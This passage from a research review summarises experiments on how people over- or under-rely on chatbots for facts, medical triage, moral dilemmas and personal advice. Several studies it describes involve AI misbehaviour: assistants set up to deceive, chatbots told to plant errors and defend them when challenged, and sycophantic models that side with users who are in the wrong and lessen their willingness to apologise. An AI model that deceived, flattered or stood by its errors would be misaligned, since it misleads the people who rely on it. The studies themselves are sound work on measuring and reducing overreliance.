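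The results depended on whether people had watched the part of the video with the answer. Among those who hadn't, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 points for videos under a minute and 35 points for longer ones, compared with having no assistant. With the deceiving assistant, only about 20% of their answers were right, while people who had watched the relevant part lost just five to nine points. Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group, which suggests that most deceived participants didn't notice.

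A minority noticed something was wrong. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video on 8% of questions when the assistant was helpful and 16% when it was deceiving. With longer videos, the figures were 10% and 14%.

Møller and colleagues say their result reflects trust built by the earlier, helpful answers, not how people would treat an assistant that had deceived them from the start. Use of the assistant without the video did rise over the three rounds, by 15 to 17 percentage points. But people who skipped the videos in the first two rounds had no independent evidence that those answers were right, and may just have learned that asking was quicker. Jones and colleagues' participants trusted their chatbot from the first question, so the helpful rounds may not have been needed to build trust.

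### Whether it made sense to follow

Most of these participants could not have known how unreliable their chatbot was, so following it may have been reasonable even though it turned out badly.

The break-even accuracy differs greatly between the experiments, because people had different alternatives to the chatbot.

| Experiment | Alternative to the chatbot | Right without the chatbot | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
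|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Thinking alone | 46% | about 36% |
| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | Thinking alone, with more effort | 64% | about 53% |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, fifth pair | Searching the web | 93% | about 93% |

The first two break-even points come from what people gained when the chatbot was right and lost when it was wrong. The third equals the accuracy of web search, because people with the AI tool were right exactly as often as the tool was. All three depend on the assumption that people would follow the chatbot at the same rates if its accuracy changed.

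On the test of hard factual questions described earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon was right in about 93% of the answers it gave and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 79%. A chatbot that accurate easily beats unaided thinking on puzzles like Shaw and Nave's. It wouldn't beat a careful web search on a question as easy to look up as a car's dimensions, though few people would get 93% of the hard factual questions right by searching. The objection that it is rational to trust the chatbot is therefore strong against the puzzle experiments, where the alternative was a person's own first thought. It is weaker where people could easily check a reliable source, as Møller and colleagues' participants could.

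Experiments with planted errors also exaggerate how often people are harmed. Shaw and Nave's participants adopted a wrong answer in about 40% of their consultations, because half of the answers were wrong and people adopted four fifths of those. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had still adopted four fifths of its wrong answers, they would have adopted a wrong answer in 4% of consultations.

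However, people may well follow a larger share of wrong answers at home than in the laboratory, because people who rarely meet an error have little reason to look for one. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw raises the related worry that people who find AI writes good code may start to rely on it for mental health questions, where it may be much less accurate.

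*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a more realistic error rate, with the AI's advice right 75% of the time. Richer ways of presenting the advice made participants agree with it more often, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. This gives some support to the idea that people are poor at choosing which answers to follow.

### Right answers that people did not use

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the question and people mostly followed the answer. But patients have to decide for themselves what to tell the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 people in Britain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read about everyday medical problems, such as a persistent headache, as if they were the patient. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance,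 and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

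The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

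The second loss was larger. Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, people later named a relevant one no more than about half the time, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants adopted 92.7% of their chatbot's right answers. This looks like underreliance, though people may have failed to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones rather than rejected it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave one answer, while the medical chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were relevant. People named 1.3 conditions on average, and 39% of those were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

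The models also made mistakes. Two people gave a model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room, which would have been dangerous to follow.

Participants used the three models between August and October 2024, and today's chatbots would probably give better advice from the same messages. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will help real users as much as their test scores suggest. A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, and the second by saying plainly which condition is most likely and what to do about it. Exam scores might not reflect either improvement, because exam questions already contain everything the model needs.

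Tests with simulated patients may not show how well a chatbot helps real people. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people using the same chatbots. They also did well on different cases from the ones real people did well on. A company that tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how much it helped, and would not have known which illnesses people were most likely to miss.

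## How the form and tone of an answer change reliance

Many participants in Bean and colleagues' study had the right diagnosis in their chat but failed to pick it out, so a chatbot can give a right answer in a form that people don't use. Other researchers have studied form directly by keeping the questions and answers the same and varying one feature of the presentation, such as how certain the wording sounds, whether there are links to sources or how friendly the chatbot is.

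### Sounding certain

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested the effect of wording almost in isolation. All 135 participants spoke English, and 45 each also spoke French, German or Japanese. They saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, half in English and half in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. When the opening sounded certain, they chose to rely on the reply 65% of the time, averaged over the four languages.

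Rathi and colleagues also measured how often confident answers are wrong. They had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each language, after giving them sample answers that showed how to express certainty or doubt. A model's overconfidence rate is the share of its confidently worded answers that were wrong. The researchers multiplied this by the rate at which people rely on confidently worded answers to get what they call the overreliance risk.

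| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that are wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk with GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Overreliance risk with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a confident answer is wrong and someone relies on it, provided that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That was bound to be true in this experiment, because participants never saw the answers, but people at home can reject an answer that looks absurd. The measure also leaves out answers that don't sound certain. GPT-4o worded 42% of its English answers confidently, so only about 3% of all its English answers would be confident, wrong and relied on. The two rates also come from different kinds of question,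 geography trivia and school or professional exams.

The 65% figure may not be too high. GPT-4o's confident answers in English were right 89% of the time, and people relied on confident English wording only 66% of the time. The bigger problem is that the wording was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the two Llama models were no more accurate. Someone who accepted the confident answers and looked up the rest would have done little better than someone who looked up the same number of answers chosen at random.

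All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at matching their wording to their accuracy. But more hedging might not make readers more careful, because people seem to discount hedges they hear all the time. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its answers in Japanese, where phrases like "I think" are common in ordinary speech, and the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

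Hedging can still reduce reliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed people a fictional AI search engine's answers to medical questions. People agreed less often with answers that began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Participants could consult other sources. According to *The Decision to Verify*, those who searched the web agreed less blindly and were more accurate. Even so, people who saw the AI's answers were less accurate overall than people who didn't.

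### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, and often links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants took contradictions as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable, and asked it for sources to check what it said.

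The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered hard factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

Explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Links also made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and rely less on wrong ones. Participants' opinions of the answers didn't reflect this difference. Either addition made people more confident, more inclined to think the answer justified and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A company that tested the two features by asking users what they thought of the answers would therefore see little reason to prefer links.

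*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, attributes the difference to how much effort it takes to check an answer. A link makes checking easier, whereas an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. The explanation also comes from the same model as the answer, so it can repeat the same mistake.

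Links can only help in this way if people open them. Kim and colleagues note that participants in an earlier experiment rarely did. In *The Decision to Verify*, a browser extension recorded the pages people visited, and links from the chatbot accounted for only 1% of visits to ordinary websites. People who wanted to check mostly ran their own search. Links that people don't open may only make an answer look well researched.

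Three of the 12 explanations that supported Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. People followed these answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. But the researchers hadn't chosen at random which explanations would contain contradictions, so people might already have doubted Theta on those three questions.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, wrote a consistent and a contradictory version of every answer. One contradictory answer stated that scuba diving is possible at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later that it is completely banned in the area. People agreed with consistent answers 85% of the time and with contradictory ones 62% of the time.

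People accepted 62% of answers that contradicted themselves, but this is weaker evidence that they didn't scrutinise the answers than an earlier section suggested. The questions had only two options, and participants had to choose one. Someone who noticed the contradiction but knew nothing about Port Royal could only guess, and would agree with Theta half the time. If people who noticed a contradiction guessed and everyone else agreed 85% of the time, then people noticed about two thirds of the contradictions. A cleaner test would let participants decline to answer, as Marcoccia and colleagues did.

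Chen and colleagues put contradictions into right answers as often as wrong ones, so a contradiction did not indicate whether Theta was right. People who distrusted contradictory answers probably rejected some right ones as well as wrong ones. Distrusting contradictory answers is useful with real chatbots only if they contradict themselves more often when they are wrong.

### Friendly chatbots

*The Decision to Verify* compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The chatbot was wrong on three. The warm version gave the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed by saying it would be happy to explore the subject further. Participants could also search the web or use any other chatbot.

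People with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. If warmth made no difference, an effect at least this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. The paper concludes that warmth increases overreliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high, and the corresponding chance was about 6%. Only the result for wrong answers fell below the usual 5% cutoff for significance, though the two estimates are nearly the same. It seems more likely that warmth makes people a little more agreeable in general than that it works only on errors. With right and wrong answers combined, the effect was smaller and also not significant, so the evidence that warmth does anything is fairly weak.

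Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some of the people swayed by warmth might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Warmth didn't change how often people checked, either. Asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its tone. Three liked it and four held it against the chatbot, including one who noted that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

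The two chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm one 5.7 and the neutral one 4.8, so the experiment compared a very friendly chatbot with a friendly one. Comparing the warm chatbot with a curt one might have shown a larger difference. The participants may also have been unusual, because most people who started the survey quit when they learned they would have to install the tracking extension.

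Chen and colleagues changed how people thought of chatbots without changing the chatbots' answers. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group watched nothing. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video were more inclined to believe that the models have mental capacities such as intentions, and they rated the models as more human-like. But they trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video did, at 4.3 out of 7 compared with 4.8.

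In the follow-up, 604 people also answered eight factual questions with Theta's help. They agreed with Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video. These differences are small enough to be chance. The only effect on reliance was among people who had seen the machine video, who agreed with contradictory answers 57% of the time, even less often than the others did. A single video is a weak substitute for months of chatting with a companion app, and Chen and colleagues point out that trivia questions are low-stakes, so their null result gives little reassurance about a lonely user who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine.

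The experiments on warmth and companionship held the facts constant, but training a model to be friendly may change the facts it gives. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such models also became more sycophantic. Its instructions for a warm style include validating the user's feelings, saying "we" and writing as if to a trusted friend, without changing any factual detail. If the result holds for the chatbots people use, warmth could make wrong answers more common and also make people more willing to accept them. An experiment in which the warm and neutral chatbots give the same facts can detect only the second effect.

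A personal style doesn't always increase reliance. In the 2024 experiment on medical questions, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced agreement more than the impersonal wording did. First-person wording can make expressions of doubt more noticeable, as well as expressions of enthusiasm.

### Warnings, highlights and hints

Designers have tried to make people more careful by changing the answer itself. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such remedies on 400 people. Participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good, and split participants into four groups:

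| Group | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Control | The advice and an explanation |
| Disclaimer | The same advice, with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem |
| Highlighting | The same advice, with words the model had been unsure of marked in red or pink |
| Implied answer | An argument for the answer, or the steps of the calculation, without the answer itself |

The researchers highlighted tokens according to the probability the model computed for each one, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. Implying the answer instead of stating it was meant to make people think, because they had to follow the argument to find out what the model recommended.

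On the reasoning questions, highlighting and implied answers both made people better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, though that could have been chance. Only the disclaimer reliably made people more selective, and none of the three did so on the jar questions. There, implied answers again helped people ignore bad advice, but they took much longer to read and, by the most sensitive measure, also made people ignore good advice. People who saw highlighting were less willing to adopt a good estimate in full.

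None of the remedies had a clear effect on final accuracy in either task. Across all the groups, people got 36% of the reasoning questions right on their own and 46% after seeing the model's advice. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the model had it. People's confidence was also an unreliable guide, since in some conditions it rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

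The disclaimer worked best on the reasoning questions, which is odd because it was the same sentence every time and didn't indicate which advice was wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to read the question again. With only two reasoning questions and several comparisons, the result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that is always there.

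A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it covered. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail were more promising, and in another study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because such descriptions give people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

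The effect of highlighting may also depend on the question. Highlighting reduced overreliance in Spatharioti and colleagues' second experiment on choosing cars, as Bo and colleagues note. A car's cargo space is one number, so a highlight on it shows the reader what to look up. But a bad argument can be made up of likely next words, so highlighting based on word probability may not show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

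### Swapping one error for the other

A change to the answers that makes people more suspicious of all of them reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Whether people end up better off depends on how often the chatbot is right and on what they do instead of following it.

The formula from the first section of the report gives the size of the effect. There, *q* was the chance that the chatbot is right and *s* the chance that the user is right without it. If a warning lowers the follow rate by *x* for right answers and by *y* for wrong ones, the share of questions the user gets right changes by

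(1 − *q*)*sy* − *q*(1 − *s*)*x*

The first term is the gain from rejecting wrong answers, which helps only if the user then finds the right one. The second is the loss from rejecting right answers, which hurts only if the user then gets the question wrong. Here is what happens if a warning lowers both follow rates by 10 percentage points:

| Chatbot right (*q*) | User right without it (*s*) | Change in questions the user gets right |
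|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 50% | 4 points fewer |
| 90% | 93% | 0.3 points more |

The top row is close to the conditions in many experiments, where the chatbot is wrong half the time and general suspicion does no harm. The middle row is closer to asking a good chatbot about something you don't know. There the same warning makes people worse off. To do no net harm, it would have to reduce their reliance on wrong answers nine times as much as their reliance on right ones. A remedy that seems harmless in an experiment can therefore do harm in everyday use.

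In the bottom row, users who don't follow the chatbot look the answer up, and are right as often as Spatharioti and colleagues' web searchers were on the difficult pair of cars. Here even general suspicion helps a little, but the user does a lot of extra searching to get three more questions right in a thousand. A warning is useful mainly when people have a better source to check.

In *The Decision to Verify*, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, while people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. The researchers picked questions on which web sources disagree, so this may not be true of easier ones. Participants also didn't check mainly the answers that needed it. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with it, but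 they rejected its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

The way researchers score a remedy can hide the fact that it makes people follow less good advice as well as less bad advice. Bo and colleagues' main measure divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice, and a higher ratio counts as more appropriate reliance. Suppose a warning lowers the first rate from 80% to 50% and the second from 60% to 30%. The ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.7, which looks like an improvement, but the gap between the rates is still 20 points. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the user alone is right half the time, the share of questions the user gets right would fall by 12 percentage points. The two separate rates, which Bo and colleagues also report, are the figures to look at first.

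### Questions that come before the answer

Many chatbots now ask the user a question or two before they recommend anything. This should produce better answers, especially when the user has left something out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how these questions affect the people who answer them.

The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Each decision had three requirements, which stayed on the screen. For each one, an assistant wrote a plan with a paragraph on each part of the decision. One of the three plans met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing an installation that would take two weeks. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to fit the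 lock themselves, and tailored the plan to their answers.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a plan with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average confidence in using the plan unchanged, out of 100 | 61 | 68 |

The questions raised acceptance of good and bad plans by about the same amount. Some of the rise was justified, because participants could also ask for changes to suit their taste, and plans that took their preferences into account needed fewer changes. But matching the user's tastes doesn't make up for breaking a requirement. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a plan when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in the part it hadn't asked about. The second figure is close to the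 39% for people who answered no questions, so the questions seem to have reassured people mainly about the subjects they covered. Someone who had just told the assistant they would fit the lock themselves may have assumed it had got the rest of the installation right too.

People who answered questions were more satisfied, felt that the assistant understood them better, and relied on it more, but their general trust in it was no higher. The companion video changed people's beliefs and trust but not their reliance. Measuring satisfaction or trust is therefore not a safe substitute for measuring reliance.

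If an assistant is nearly always right, a user may be better off reading its plan quickly. Quick reading is riskier when missing one requirement would be a serious problem. An assistant could ask its questions and then list the user's requirements beside the parts of the plan that meet them, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

### Catching overreliance as it happens

A warning that appeared only when someone was about to accept a mistake would avoid much of the swap, but the software would have to recognise when that was happening. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of that moment in people's mouse and keyboard use.

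Researchers gave 77 people access to a chatbot and had them rank equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as false admission prices, and to defend them if anyone objected. They recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste, and used software to group similar stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds. They then compared these groups with how much the chatbot's errors had affected each person's work.

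In the trip task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the summary and trip tasks, some people read the task closely before turning to the chatbot, but none of those who relied on it most did. In the ranking task, some people went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and finished the ranking themselves.

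Some of those who relied heavily on the chatbot paused, asked it a question, and then accepted its answer anyway. Asking the chatbot to check itself helped little here because it had instructions to stand by its errors. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* who trusted chatbots more tended to send theirs more messages and open fewer outside sources.

These signs aren't ready for use in a warning system. Some are based on very few people, including one ranking pattern based on only seven. Copying is also linked to errors partly because someone who pastes more of the chatbot's text into a travel plan will paste more of its mistakes. And copying a right answer looks the same on the screen as copying a wrong one. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, a system that warned people whenever they copied would mostly interrupt them when they were right to rely on it.

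## Experiments on opinions, moral questions and personal advice

Experimenters can't look up whether someone should apologise to their sister, so when they study advice of this kind they can't measure separately how often people follow right and wrong answers. They can find out whether a chatbot changed what people think or do, which shows how far people rely on it but not whether they were mistaken to do so.

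### Measuring influence without an answer key

The simplest method is to ask people for their opinion, show them the chatbot's advice and ask again. But people often answer differently the second time even without advice, because they have thought some more or put the slider in a slightly different place. Randomly choosing which advice each person gets solves this problem. Suppose two groups start at 50 on a scale from "keep the car" (0) to "sell it" (100). A chatbot tells one group to sell and the other to keep, and they end at 62 and 46. If the advice was equally strong in both directions, it moved each group by 8 points, and both would have drifted 4 points towards selling without it. Looking only at the first group would overstate the effect as 12 points.

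Researchers can also ask people a few weeks later what they did. Actions matter more than ratings on a scale, but they are harder to attribute to the chatbot. For example, someone who sees a dentist after a chatbot recommends it may already have had an appointment.

### Moral advice about a laptop

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave British adults everyday dilemmas in which a person's own interest conflicts with somebody else's. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. In another, a person has promised to go to a birthday party on the night their favourite band is playing. Participants indicated what the person should do on a 100-point slider between the selfish choice and the altruistic one.

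In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. The advice was always selfish for some participants and always altruistic for the others. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed author made no clear difference to the advice's effect. Lower trust therefore doesn't seem to stop people from taking the advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four earlier studies in which over 2,600 people also trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones.

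In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried a chatbot presented as AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to give half of the participants useless advice. It told one person, who had asked about teammates not doing their share, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then read sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma and answered it again.

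Landes and colleagues report an average change of 18.5 points, but this figure seems to include changes in the opposite direction to the advice. Their statistical model gives the net movement towards the advice:

| What AdviceAI had been like before | Altruistic advice | Selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points | 18 points |
| Absurd | 11 points | 18 points |

Selfish advice may have moved people further because they had more room to move in that direction. In the third experiment, which used the same kind of dilemma, the average first answer was already three quarters of the way to the altruistic end of the scale.

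A record of absurd advice didn't make the chatbot's next piece of advice less persuasive. Jones and colleagues found nearly the opposite with factual questions, as long as people learned the correct answers. Those participants mostly couldn't judge the next answer themselves, so the chatbot's record was the best evidence they had. Most people feel able to judge advice about a promise to an uncle, so participants here may have considered only the advice in front of them.

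The third experiment tested whether people were weighing the reasons or just deferring to the recommendation. All 663 participants read advice to make the selfish choice. Some read ordinary reasons for it, for example that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. Others read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, added to keep the length equal. The rest read that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that aliens scan the internet for fair laptop sales.

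The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. The recommendation with ordinary reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the reported averages, but the difference could easily be chance. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, which the researchers hadn't predicted. They conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough" and stop deferring when they notice something obviously wrong with it. They also cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, which used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others and likewise found that adding a justification made no difference.

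The evidence for deference is weaker than it looks. The "good" reasons relied on the obvious fact that $300 is more than $200, so they told people little they couldn't have thought of themselves. People might have responded more to a reason they hadn't considered, such as that the uncle already owned a better laptop. The bare recommendation may also have prompted some people to think again about the money, which isn't deference. A group that reread the dilemma without a recommendation would have helped separate these explanations. The experiment was also too small to rule out that good reasons add 3 points.

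Participants' explanations of their own answers weren't very informative. Most said the advice hadn't affected them. Those who had read ordinary reasons were more likely than those who had read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink, although the two groups' answers shifted by similar amounts. The advice rarely overrode people's own judgement. Even when told to take the $300, or to make the equivalent selfish choice in another dilemma, people on average still leaned towards the altruistic choice.

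### Personal advice, weeks later

People can move a slider in a survey without changing how they act. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked what people went on to do in their own lives. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

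By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies, because GPT-4o gives advice about those too.

The 75.6% isn't comparable with the follow rates in the puzzle experiments. It is self-reported, and participants may have wanted to seem cooperative. A 20-minute conversation can also contain many suggestions, and someone who acted on only one could reasonably say they had followed the advice. People also shape the advice they get. If a man says he has been meaning to walk more and GPT-4o suggests a daily walk, he can follow the advice without relying on it. People followed advice they found surprising somewhat more often, which suggests that they weren't only doing what they had already planned. But unlike Landes and colleagues, the researchers didn't randomly choose what GPT-4o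 recommended, so they can't say how much the advice changed people's behaviour.

The researchers randomly varied GPT-4o's instructions. Giving it people's questionnaire answers and personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to follow good practice in therapy, or to give more practical advice, made no clear difference. A chatbot that can draw on months of conversations has far more information about its user than a questionnaire provides, so personal information may have a larger effect in everyday use.

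The study gives two ways to check whether people take more care when more is at stake. The first is how serious the problem was, as judged by the participant and by a language model. People followed advice most often on moderately serious problems and least often on the most serious ones, but even then 62% said they had followed it. The second is how consequential, time-consuming and hard to undo the recommended action was, which made no reliable difference to whether people followed the advice.

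Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. But a person with a serious problem may have more reason to act, and the study couldn't separate the effects of greater caution and greater need. They also note that most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the results are little evidence of how people would use advice on a decision like whether to leave a marriage.

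The advice was mostly harmless. An automatic filter, trained on the judgements of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, blocked potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. These made up 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, and without the filter 22 participants would have received at least one. People who followed the advice were relying on it, but there is little reason to think they relied on it too much.

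Discussing a problem with the chatbot didn't make people feel better. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, which is unsurprising after 20 minutes spent on a problem. Two to three weeks later, the difference had gone and both groups were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion improves people's mood, or perhaps people who are already motivated both act and feel better.

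This doesn't show that the advice was useless. Someone who used it to negotiate a pay rise could be better off without scoring differently on questionnaires about mood, anxiety and depression. Nor did the experiment compare GPT-4o with a friend or a counsellor, whose advice might not raise well-being after one conversation either. But a company can't point to how many users follow its chatbot's advice as proof that the advice helps them. (The version of GPT-4o dated from May 2024, and newer chatbots may give better advice, or more persuasive advice.)

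### Hearing that you were right

Sycophantic advice is easy to accept because it usually requires nothing of the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how such advice affects people in the middle of a quarrel.

In two of their experiments, Americans imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what "they" had done. In a third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how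 willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

| Difference between people with approving and disapproving replies | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

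The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people know much more about their own quarrels and care more about them. In letters to the other person, three quarters of the participants who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received an approving one.

People also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% better, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more sycophantic.

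In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, half of the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no clear effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. In the other experiment, the researchers said the reply came from either a person or an AI. This label affected neither outcome, although people trusted the source more when they were told it was a person. Both outcomes depended on whose side the reply took. Making a chatbot sound colder or labelling its answers as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to help.

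Users also can't easily recognise this kind of sycophancy. The chatbots rarely told people outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language (Stanford University, 2026). One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The chatbot replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". It was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an omission that is hard for users to notice when they have just described their own.

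The experiments compared approval with disapproval, not with a neutral reply or no reply. In the live chat, people with the disapproving chatbot rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right, and people with the approving one at about 5.2. If they would have given 4.2 without talking to anyone, approval distorted their judgement. If they would have given 5.2, approval had no effect, and the criticism made people reconsider. In that case, a sycophantic chatbot doesn't change its users' views, but they miss the second opinion they might have had. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

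Some people in the live chats must also have been in the right, and the disapproving chatbot gave them the worse advice, but nobody checked which people these were. The imagined conflicts at least came with the forum's verdict, though that is only its users' opinion. In their reply to Shaoshuai Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no single human standard is perfect, because people treat a chatbot variously as an adviser, editor, assistant or neutral outsider, and expect a different amount of agreement from each.

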